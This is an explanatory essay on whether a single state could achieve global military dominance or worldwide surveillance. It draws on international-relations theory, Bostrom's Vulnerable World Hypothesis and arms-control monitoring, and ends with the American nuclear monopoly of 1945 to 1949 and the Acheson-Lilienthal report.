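# Whether any single state could build unilateral surveillance or military dominance

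## What dominance would require and why rivals resist it

Dominance, in the strict sense, is the ability of one state to impose its will on every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, on matters they consider vital. No state has ever had it over the whole world. People asked whether one could in 1945, when the United States began four years as the only country with atomic bombs, and they asked again with the arrival of spy satellites, accurate missiles, missile defences and artificial intelligence (AI). Global surveillance is the related ability to observe people, communications and military forces inside every state without that state's consent. Other governments have strong reasons to prevent both dominance and surveillance of this kind. Theories of how they do so, and of when they fail, come mostly from the field of international relations.

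### Reach, strength and dominance

Dominance requires more than worldwide reach or being the strongest state. The United States had both after the Cold War. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, credited it with armed forces roughly ten times as powerful as any other country's, close to half of the world's military spending, and an ocean-going navy stronger than all the others combined. He described the world as unipolar, meaning that it had a single great power, but he did not regard the United States as a hegemon, which is a state strong enough to control how all the others behave abroad.

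Monteiro classifies the other states by whether they can deter the strongest one. A "major power" has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against any attacker, and a "minor power" does not. Wealth matters little in this classification. Every nuclear-armed state other than the United States is a major power, including both China and North Korea, while Japan, with one of the largest economies in the world, is a minor one. The United States spent thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War at war, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and none of its opponents had nuclear weapons. It had the reach and strength to fight them far from home, but not to dictate to Russia or China.

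Control also comes in degrees. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) adopts the political scientist Michael Doyle's definition of hegemony as effective control by one political unit over the foreign policy of another. Dominance then depends on how much of the world a state controls in this way. Even Rome, the standard example of an empire that ruled its entire known world, did not rule neighbours such as the tribes of Scotland and Germany or the Parthian Empire in the east, so it dominated the Mediterranean but never achieved dominance by the strict definition.

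Surveillance is a separate capacity, because a state that can see a rival's missiles may still be unable to stop the rival from firing them. It matters for dominance mainly because a state has to find a rival's forces before it can destroy them.

### The security dilemma

Governments obviously resist a neighbour that openly wants to rule them, but they also resist neighbours that want only to be safe. Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that the others will attack. Each therefore gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Their preparations then confirm the first group's fears.

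The standard analysis is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis notes that a householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars, but few military measures are so harmless. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, and any navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis considers the complaint half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

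Jervis treats the dilemma as a game in which two states each choose to cooperate, by showing restraint, or to defect, by arming. He ranks the outcomes but does not assign them values, so the numbers below are illustrative. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's, and higher is better.

| | B shows restraint | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
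| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but they may still fail to reach it. Suppose A believes that B will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. B makes the same calculation about A, so each state's doubt gives the other a reason to doubt. Even a sincere government cannot remove this doubt, because it may be replaced within ten years and cannot bind its successors.

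Military planners have reasoned this way. A 1903 British army memorandum, which Jervis quotes, considered railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage at some cost. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

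If we swap the 4s and the 3s, each state's favourite outcome is to be armed while the other is not. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round arming is the better choice whatever the other side does. Cooperation can make sense again if the two expect to keep meeting indefinitely. A state that wants dominance has preferences of this kind. Its rivals cannot reliably tell whether they face such a state or a merely nervous one, so it is safer to plan for a state that wants dominance. Great strength does not reassure them either because, as Jervis points out, a state that becomes invulnerable by outgrowing everyone else can then exploit them safely.

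### Whether attack is easier than defence

The severity of the dilemma depends above all on what happens to a state that shows restraint while its rival arms. The table gives that outcome a value of 1. If the value is *x* instead and the other numbers stay the same, restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*). If attack is easy and the unprepared state may lose its independence, *x* could be −5, and A must be more than 87.5 per cent sure that B will show restraint before doing the same. If defence is easy and A can catch up later, *x* could be 1.5, and anything above a one-in-three chance of B's restraint is enough.

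Strategists call this the offence-defence balance. Jervis splits it into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, arms races tend to die down, because each response is smaller than the increase that provoked it. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither government wanted.

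Leaders act on what they believe about this balance, and they have often been wrong. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century persuaded Europe's governments that the attacker would win the next war too. They raised their arms budgets, recruited allies in advance and, in the summer of 1914, hurried to mobilise. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for enemy territory. By the 1930s Britain and France were too confident in the defender's advantage, while Germany looked for ways to overcome it.

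A second variable is whether a state can arm for defence in a way that others recognise as defensive. Fortifications are the clearest case, since they can keep an enemy out but cannot be used to invade. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns are more useful for breaking through defences, as most delegations at the interwar disarmament conferences agreed. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, can only hit aircraft that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover.

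When offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones, potential victims have time to respond. An aggressor must first build and deploy the means of attack, which Jervis observes almost always takes a while and is hard to disguise. The number of weapons can be a sign of intent, as can their type. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted a heavy cruiser force 70 per cent as large as the American one, and the United States insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman explained that the difference would make an American attack possible, so Japan read the refusal as a sign of intent.

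Combining the two variables gives what Jervis calls four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety arm as aggressors do and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is mild, and cautious states can usually live with each other. Most of history looks like this. |
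| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm without alarming others and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

A state that seeks dominance needs attack to have the advantage over defence, and it needs to be the only state that can use that advantage. Its rivals will try to keep the advantage with defence or, if they can't, make attack unattractive in some other way.

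### Deterrence and the second strike

The other way is deterrence, which means preventing an action by making it look futile or too harmful to the attacker. Deterrence by denial aims to convince the attacker that the attempt will fail, for example with a line of forts or a well-placed army. Deterrence by punishment accepts that the attack may succeed but threatens retaliation.

For most of history, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons had changed this. A state with nuclear weapons can do terrible harm to an enemy's population without first defeating its army, even while losing the war. This is why a much weaker state can resist a much stronger one as long as it keeps the ability to inflict that harm.

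Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation may be enough to deter a stronger state. Suppose that coercing a rival would bring a gain worth 10, and that nuclear retaliation would bring a loss worth 10,000. The stronger state then loses on average if the chance of retaliation is higher than one in a thousand. But the weaker state can't protect everything this way, because carrying out its threat would ruin it too. The threat is believable when its survival or territory is at stake, and much less believable over a fishing dispute. This is why the definition of dominance refers to vital matters.

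This assumes that the weaker state's weapons survive long enough to be used. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Governments pursue it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Jervis argues that when both sides have it, the effect is the same as if defence had the advantage, although neither can defend its cities. Security becomes cheap. In 1978 the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Both sides can be secure at once, because neither has to respond to every addition to the other's arsenal or gains by striking first in a crisis.

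Deterrence also reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive." In Jervis's account, a missile aimed at a city is defensive because its owner can credibly use it only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. A system that protects a state's own cities is offensive because it lets that state threaten others without fear of retaliation.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that contests between nuclear powers depend less on who has more weapons or money than on who cares more about the outcome and will run more risk, a "balance of nerves". The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. But on questions that matter enough to Russia, its government can always raise the danger of nuclear escalation, which limits what the United States can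 extract.

States can still pressure or fight each other below the ceiling, and strategists disagree about how firm it is. Some hold that a larger arsenal still helps, either because other governments take it as a sign of will or because its owner could fight a slow war of limited nuclear strikes. Jervis replies that such advantages exist mostly in the minds of those who believe in them. A government that consistently dismisses limited nuclear war as a delusion gives its opponent little reason to begin one. His reply has force, but it depends on what each side believes about the other, and those beliefs can differ. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist who was most confident in nuclear deterrence, wrote in 1988 that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, objects that this confidence assumes leaders are rational and share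 an idea of deterrence. Russian doctrine uses the term for a continuous campaign of military and non-military pressure, in peace as well as war. Two governments can therefore both practise "deterrence" and badly misread each other, and Zatsepina expects AI systems that speed up decisions to make this worse. Her objection casts doubt on whether deterrence will keep the peace, but it does not make dominance easier, because a state seeking it would have to coerce an opponent whose reactions it understands poorly.

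### Balancing, and why it often fails

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) argues that states respond to a dangerous concentration of power by balancing, which means building up their own arms or forming alliances to offset the strongest state. Building up includes copying the weapons and institutions that made that state strong. If the theory is right, a bid for dominance defeats itself, because it creates more opposition the closer it comes to success. European history seems to support this. Coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler, and powers at the edge of the European system, above all Russia and the United States, intervened when those at its centre could not cope.

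The main objection to relying on this mechanism is that Europe may be an exception. Kaufman and colleagues collected eight studies of other state systems, including the ancient Middle East, Greece, India and China, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They report that one state rose to hegemony "over and over again". Rome absorbed or subdued the powers around the Mediterranean. In China, several states of similar rank fought and allied with one another for more than two centuries before the kingdom of Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals in 221 BCE.

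Potential victims had every reason to combine against such conquerors but failed to, partly because of a collective action problem. Every threatened state benefits if the conqueror is stopped, but each would rather a neighbour did it. Distant states wait. States on the front line, facing overwhelming force, may submit on mild terms rather than risk destruction, and some join the conqueror for a share of the spoils. States may also be unsure which power is the real danger, since several can look threatening at once, and an alliance against an old threat may clear the way for a new one. Victoria Hui, who wrote the volume's chapter on China, stresses that conquerors deliberately exploit these weaknesses by offering separate deals to coalition members, bribing officials and setting factions inside a target state against each other. Copying the leading state's methods is also hard, because reforms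 that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people within it.

Even rivals willing to form a coalition may decide that it is too late to balance against the leading state. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the American lead was too large for any state to challenge in any of the main elements of power for decades. As long as the burden of trying was prohibitive, lesser states would do better to side with the United States. Waltz and others had expected new great powers to restore a balance soon after the Soviet collapse. On Wohlforth's view, a rising state is more likely to provoke a coalition on its way up than once it is far ahead.

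The record since then supports neither side completely. No military alliance formed against the United States in the 1990s. Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, warned against concluding that nobody was balancing, since states can work to loosen a leading power's hold in other ways and a new distribution of power takes time to appear. Joshua Shifrinson, in a 2023 commentary for the Cato Institute, argued that a new distribution had appeared. He cited American officials' doubts that a defence budget of nearly a trillion dollars could meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and their search for Asian partners against China. In *Review of Unrest Assured* (2012), Wohlforth still considered balancing against the United States very unlikely, but he modified part of his case. He accepted that the major states fought so little not only because of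 American power but also because the United States chose to provide security in the most important regions.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) summarises its author's review of four books on the subject. The review concluded that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, but that a weak version is tenable if it separates states' behaviour from the result. States often try to balance, but their efforts don't guarantee that a balance will follow. Rivals have usually stopped bids for dominance, but that record alone is not enough reason to expect them to stop another.

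### How nuclear weapons change the requirement

Nuclear weapons supply such a reason. The premodern states that failed to stop Rome or Qin had to match the conqueror's armies, and most could do so only with allies. A state with a second-strike capability can deter a stronger state without matching its army, navy or economy. It does not have to find allies or wait for a neighbour to move first, so most of the collective-action problem disappears. A large lead discourages balancing because catching up is too expensive, but a state that can retaliate does not need to catch up. This is why Monteiro can count North Korea among the powers able to deter the United States.

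Nuclear weapons protect only the states that have them, and perhaps their close allies. While a state is still building its arsenal, a rival may be tempted to launch a preventive attack for fear of facing a worse balance later. More important, a second-strike capability depends on technical conditions and can be lost. Monteiro himself lists among the American advantages a chance of a successful disarming first strike on Russia, which would destroy so much of its nuclear force that it could not retaliate effectively.

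Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, names three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state could find and destroy all of the rival's weapons, disable the networks its leaders would use to order retaliation, or build defences good enough to stop the remaining missiles. To dominate its nuclear-armed rivals by force, the strongest state would need at least one of these methods, or a combination of them, to work against every rival. Some writers expect advanced AI to make that possible, giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve and keep dominance.

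The theory alone is not enough to determine whether any state could achieve dominance, because the answer depends heavily on particular weapons, secrecy and time. Five questions help apply the theory to actual cases.

1. **What capacity did the state seek?** Watching a country, defeating its army and disarming its nuclear forces are very different ambitions, and success in one may bring the others no closer.
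2. **What could rivals see of it?** They can respond early only to what they notice, and they may also respond to a threat that is not there.
3. **What did they do?** They may hide, copy, build more, find allies, attack first or give in.
4. **How long did their answer take?** A lead of four years means little if nobody can exploit it in four years, and a great deal if somebody can.
5. **How much advantage was left?** A state may keep a large lead in weapons or intelligence after its rivals have responded and still be unable to make them yield on anything vital.

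## Bostrom's scenario of worldwide surveillance

The fullest form of global surveillance would observe every person on Earth all the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes such a system as a possible defence against technologies that would let a few people destroy civilisation. Nobody has tried to build one, so the best evidence of how rival states would react is their response to much milder forms of inspection.

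### Technologies that devastate by default

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his main example, anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could keep the method secret for long, or rid the world of glass, metal and batteries.

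The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

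Bostrom finds it plausible that this last group includes more than one person in a million, which in 2019 meant more than about 7,700 of the world's 7.7 billion people. Other black balls would cause harm through ordinary incentives. A weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, or a profitable activity might do slight damage each time and ruin the climate once billions of people took it up.

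Bostrom considers four remedies and expects little from two of them. In his view, stopping all research is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He also expects limited benefit from changing people's motives, estimating that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation, so he spreads the uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers six orders of magnitude, the risk falls by 0.3/6, or 5 per cent, and if it covers three, by 10 per cent.

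The remaining remedies are the two capacities the world lacks. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a highly illegal act. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Some dangers call for both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to monitor its population, and global governance would have to compel the unwilling states to do so.

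### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a sketch of a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. The sketch uses deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until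 an investigation needs them. Other people and programs watch the officers for abuse.

The system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on.

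Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance, and he does not conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon. He claims that the hypothesis supplies one reason in favour, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. His arguments against are that these measures could protect despots from rebellion, enable the persecution of unpopular beliefs, and create a world government that might never allow a better alternative. Futurism reported that he spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" at a TED conference.

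### Whether surveillance would reduce the danger

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look more random than it is. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can find the dangerous ones before anybody develops them. Bostrom partly anticipates this by allowing that some technologies may show signs of danger before they are invented, and he favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But he expects this approach only to buy time where no good defence exists. He also warns that studying risks can itself produce dangerous information, and a detailed map of dangerous technologies would be very useful to people who want to misuse them.

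Ćirković also argues that totalitarian surveillance could increase the number of people who want destruction. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. The mechanism is believable, but his main illustration is fictional and he does not estimate the size of the effect. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the number of would-be destroyers would add only 5 or 10 percentage points to the risk.

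The danger from those who would run the surveillance is harder to dismiss. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a global surveillance state could commit mass killings and would want the weapons it denied to others. One reader replied that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only against a biological technology that could kill billions in a single malicious use. That is true of the passage in question, but Bostrom's opening summary also states that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The reply also leaves open who would control the system. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the chance that people who study existential dangers will recommend remedies that do more harm than good.

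### What a single superpower would need

Bostrom mostly discusses global governance without specifying who would govern. He says that, for his hypothesis, one superpower would in theory be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a stabilisation scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. In a note he adds that imposing a scheme may be faster than negotiating one. But imposing one requires a state that can already force its will on the rest of the world, and in that case a weak or latent form of world government presumably exists.

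This means a state would already need to be dominant to impose worldwide surveillance, so it could not use the Panopticon to become dominant. Being stronger than other states would not be enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become the de facto world government. That would depend on whether it could counter nuclear retaliation.

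The superpower would first need devices or sensors inside every state, because intercepting communications from abroad can reveal what people tell each other but not what someone working alone is doing with a flask. The devices would need power, repairs and network connections in countries whose governments might jam them, feed them false images or arrest anyone who wore one.

Such surveillance would also need people to act on alarms. Suppose that the software wrongly flags each person once a year and that an officer takes five minutes to check each alarm. With 7.7 billion people, there would be about 21 million false alarms a day, which would take 220,000 eight-hour shifts to check. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a week, checking would take 11 million shifts a day. Officers could check alarms from anywhere, but somebody would have to reach the suspect in time. Inside a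 rival state, this would require either foreign police or local police who obey a foreign government.

Finally, the superpower would need to be able to punish states that refused. Bostrom holds that if a biological technology were deadly enough, even one state's failure to set up the necessary controls would be unacceptable. He calls a state that refused out of respect for privacy a "delinquent" member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters terrorists. The superpower would therefore have to coerce even the states best able to resist, including every one with nuclear weapons.

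### The cost

Bostrom writes that monitoring the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For 7.7 billion people, that comes to about $1.08 trillion a year. World output in 2019 was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion and the share is 0.8 per cent. The claim therefore holds at purchasing-power parity but not at market rates, where the cost would have to fall to about $114 per person. Market rates suit cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing-power parity is the better measure for the wages of local officers.

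The difference hardly affects the argument, since either share is affordable. The larger problem is that Bostrom assumes the $140 figure and does not break it down into tags, data storage, indoor sensors and staff. He does expect savings on ordinary crime to exceed the cost.

The figure also leaves out the cost of coercing states that refuse. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspection usually costs very little compared with arming or fighting. They cite Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes's *The Three Trillion Dollar War*, which estimates that the Iraq War cost the United States $3 trillion. That would pay for nearly three years of worldwide monitoring at Bostrom's price, and Iraq had only about 25 million people and no nuclear weapons. A superpower that tried to coerce a nuclear-armed state could lose its own cities.

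### Why a rival would refuse

If everyone wore a tag, missile crews, submarine captains and generals would wear one too. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break codes, because they could watch what people typed and read on their screens. Tags worn in a rival's command centre would reveal its war plans, the movements of its forces and the procedures for ordering a launch. The rival would still own its missiles, but it could no longer count on them to survive an attack or on its orders to get through, so accepting the system would mean giving up deterrence.

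Exempting the armed forces would protect those secrets but leave a large gap in the surveillance. A military laboratory is one of the most likely places for someone to make a biological weapon, and a government could enlist anyone it wanted to hide. The superpower's rivals would also see the tags before the system was finished, and they would have years to ban them, expand their arsenals and form alliances.

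Coe and Vaynman explain why states often reject far less intrusive monitoring. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually both gain from an agreement to limit arms, yet they rarely make one. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

Suppose that a state considers breaking such an agreement. Let *λ* be the chance that its secret effort succeeds before anyone can respond, *k* the cost of the effort, and *G* the value of having the new weapons rather than being caught and punished. Let *τ* be the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *S* the total value that the agreement saves for both sides, which is also the most that the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the discount on future gains, their condition for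 compliance becomes

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With illustrative values of *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *S* = 20 and *G* = 100, monitors must detect at least 39 per cent of attempts. If the weapons are twice as valuable (*G* = 200), monitors must detect at least 94 per cent.

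This minimum is the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because inspectors learn things besides whether the state is cheating. Above that maximum, the monitoring state knows so much that it would gain more by attacking or building more arms than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum.

The naval treaties between the world wars met the first requirement without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit, because civilian factories could switch to military production and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. Britain resisted inspections of these forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", and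 France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

In Iraq, inspections threatened Saddam Hussein personally. He had suspended his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman, relying on a study by Gregory Koblentz, reject an older explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. They say that no evidence supports it and a good deal contradicts it.

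In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not monitor them well enough to verify compliance. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but their government decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

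Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, but the cases differ widely, and their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Worldwide surveillance would be harder to accept than any of them. A biological laboratory is much smaller than a battleship and may look entirely civilian. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. The minimum level of monitoring would therefore be very high, and watching everyone would also reveal every other secret. A shared danger of extinction would lower the minimum by making an agreement more valuable, but it would do much less to raise the maximum, since a rival's military secrets would be as useful as before.

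### Less intrusive arrangements

The simplest alternative is for each state to watch its own people. Bostrom sees much faster progress towards this than towards global governance, and domestic surveillance would keep foreigners away from military secrets. It is unilateral only in that a government can act alone at home. Other governments could not tell whether that government was watching everyone, or whether its own officials were running a weapons programme. They would need access to the system or its recordings to check, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Bostrom also thinks stronger domestic control may worsen conflict between states, as efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda did in the past.

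States could instead watch one another. *Security without Dystopia* cites Soviet and American agreements to allow limited surveillance flights and inspections and to leave missile silos visible to satellites. A neutral body could also inspect both sides and report only violations, but both would have to trust it, and they might not, because inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated. Both arrangements depend on consent, so neither is unilateral.

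A third possibility is to limit what the watchers can learn. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* uses the term "structured transparency" for the aim of making sensitive information useful without allowing its misuse. In one design, AI software would search raw recordings inside a secure system and release only evidence of a specific threat. The system could remove names, limit how many questions investigators may ask, or delay the release of information that would help an attacker. It could also require several parties to approve a search, each with its own cryptographic key. The factory sensor in the missile treaty similarly revealed the answer to one question and hid all other information.

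Extending that principle from one factory to billions of people would be much harder. The raw recordings would still exist, and a rival would have to trust that nobody had built a hidden way into the chips or software. *Security without Dystopia* lists complexity, reliability and trust as unsolved problems. A rival that holds one of the keys can also block a search, so the superpower no longer controls the system alone. If the superpower can override that key, the rival is as exposed as it would be in the Panopticon.

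Without consent or prior dominance, a state can still watch others from outside their borders, which can be enough for some purposes. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the success of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the superpowers, after similar negotiations in 1964 had failed. Satellites let each superpower check limits on missiles in fixed silos without entering the other's territory. They could not have shown what individual people were doing inside a laboratory, and Bostrom's scenario requires that kind of monitoring.

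## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

In the summer of 1945 some people thought that the United States had become strong enough to force every other country to accept inspection. The country tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. No other country had the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In those four years the American government offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the offer failed. Some scientists, officers and politicians proposed attacking or threatening the Soviet Union before it could retaliate with atomic bombs, but the government never adopted the proposal.

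### A small arsenal

The monopoly was weaker than it sounded because the American arsenal was tiny at first and grew quickly only from 1948. Official figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* show nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals but shows the same pattern.

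| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total explosive power (megatons) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Most of these bombs were about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, and they were not ready for use. In 1948 a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one. All the teams together could prepare two a day, so an attack with fifty bombs would have taken almost a month.

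Aircraft were just as scarce. From 1946 until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, all of them B-29s from a single unit in New Mexico. They could not reach Soviet targets without bases abroad. Their crews had no fighter escorts and little detailed information about what to hit. General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command late in 1948, ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 simulated bombs landed more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres) away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target. The B-36, which could fly to the Soviet Union over the Arctic, was only beginning to enter service.

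Few Americans knew any of this. President Harry Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody, and hardly anyone in the government or the armed forces knew the total. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the 1946 law on atomic energy, complained about the secrecy in a 1949 speech, asking, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Soviet intelligence, however, seems to have had a fairly accurate count.

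### What the war plans expected

In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved a report that treated the bomb as a weapon against concentrated industry, according to the military historian Gentile. From 1946 their plans for a war with the Soviet Union relied heavily on the bomb because the Joint Chiefs expected to lose most of Europe at the start. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, 30 to 35 of them in Eastern Europe, while the United States had the equivalent of two in Germany. By American estimates, the Soviet army could overrun the Continent and the Near East as far as Cairo in six months, or by some estimates in two. These estimates probably exaggerated Soviet strength, but not by so much that Western Europe could have been defended.

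American troops would therefore retreat to Britain and the Suez area while bombers attacked Soviet industry. The United States would then raise a new army and retake Europe, much as it had in 1944. Planners did not expect the bombs alone to win the war. According to the historian Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. It estimated that the attacks would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. Stalin's government had already survived a war with Germany that killed about 27 million Soviet citizens.

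### The Baruch Plan

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American scientific research during the war, predicted in September 1944 that the country's lead in nuclear weapons would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they believed that only an international agreement against secret research and surprise attack could provide security afterwards.

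Their thinking shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, to which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed most. Most of the steps needed to produce atomic power are also needed to produce a bomb, so inspectors could never be sure what a government would do with its own plants. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own and run all the dangerous plants. Any government that held such a plant would then be in obvious violation. A government that seized one from the authority would need about a year to make enough bombs to matter, and other states could use that year to prepare. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the scheme as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

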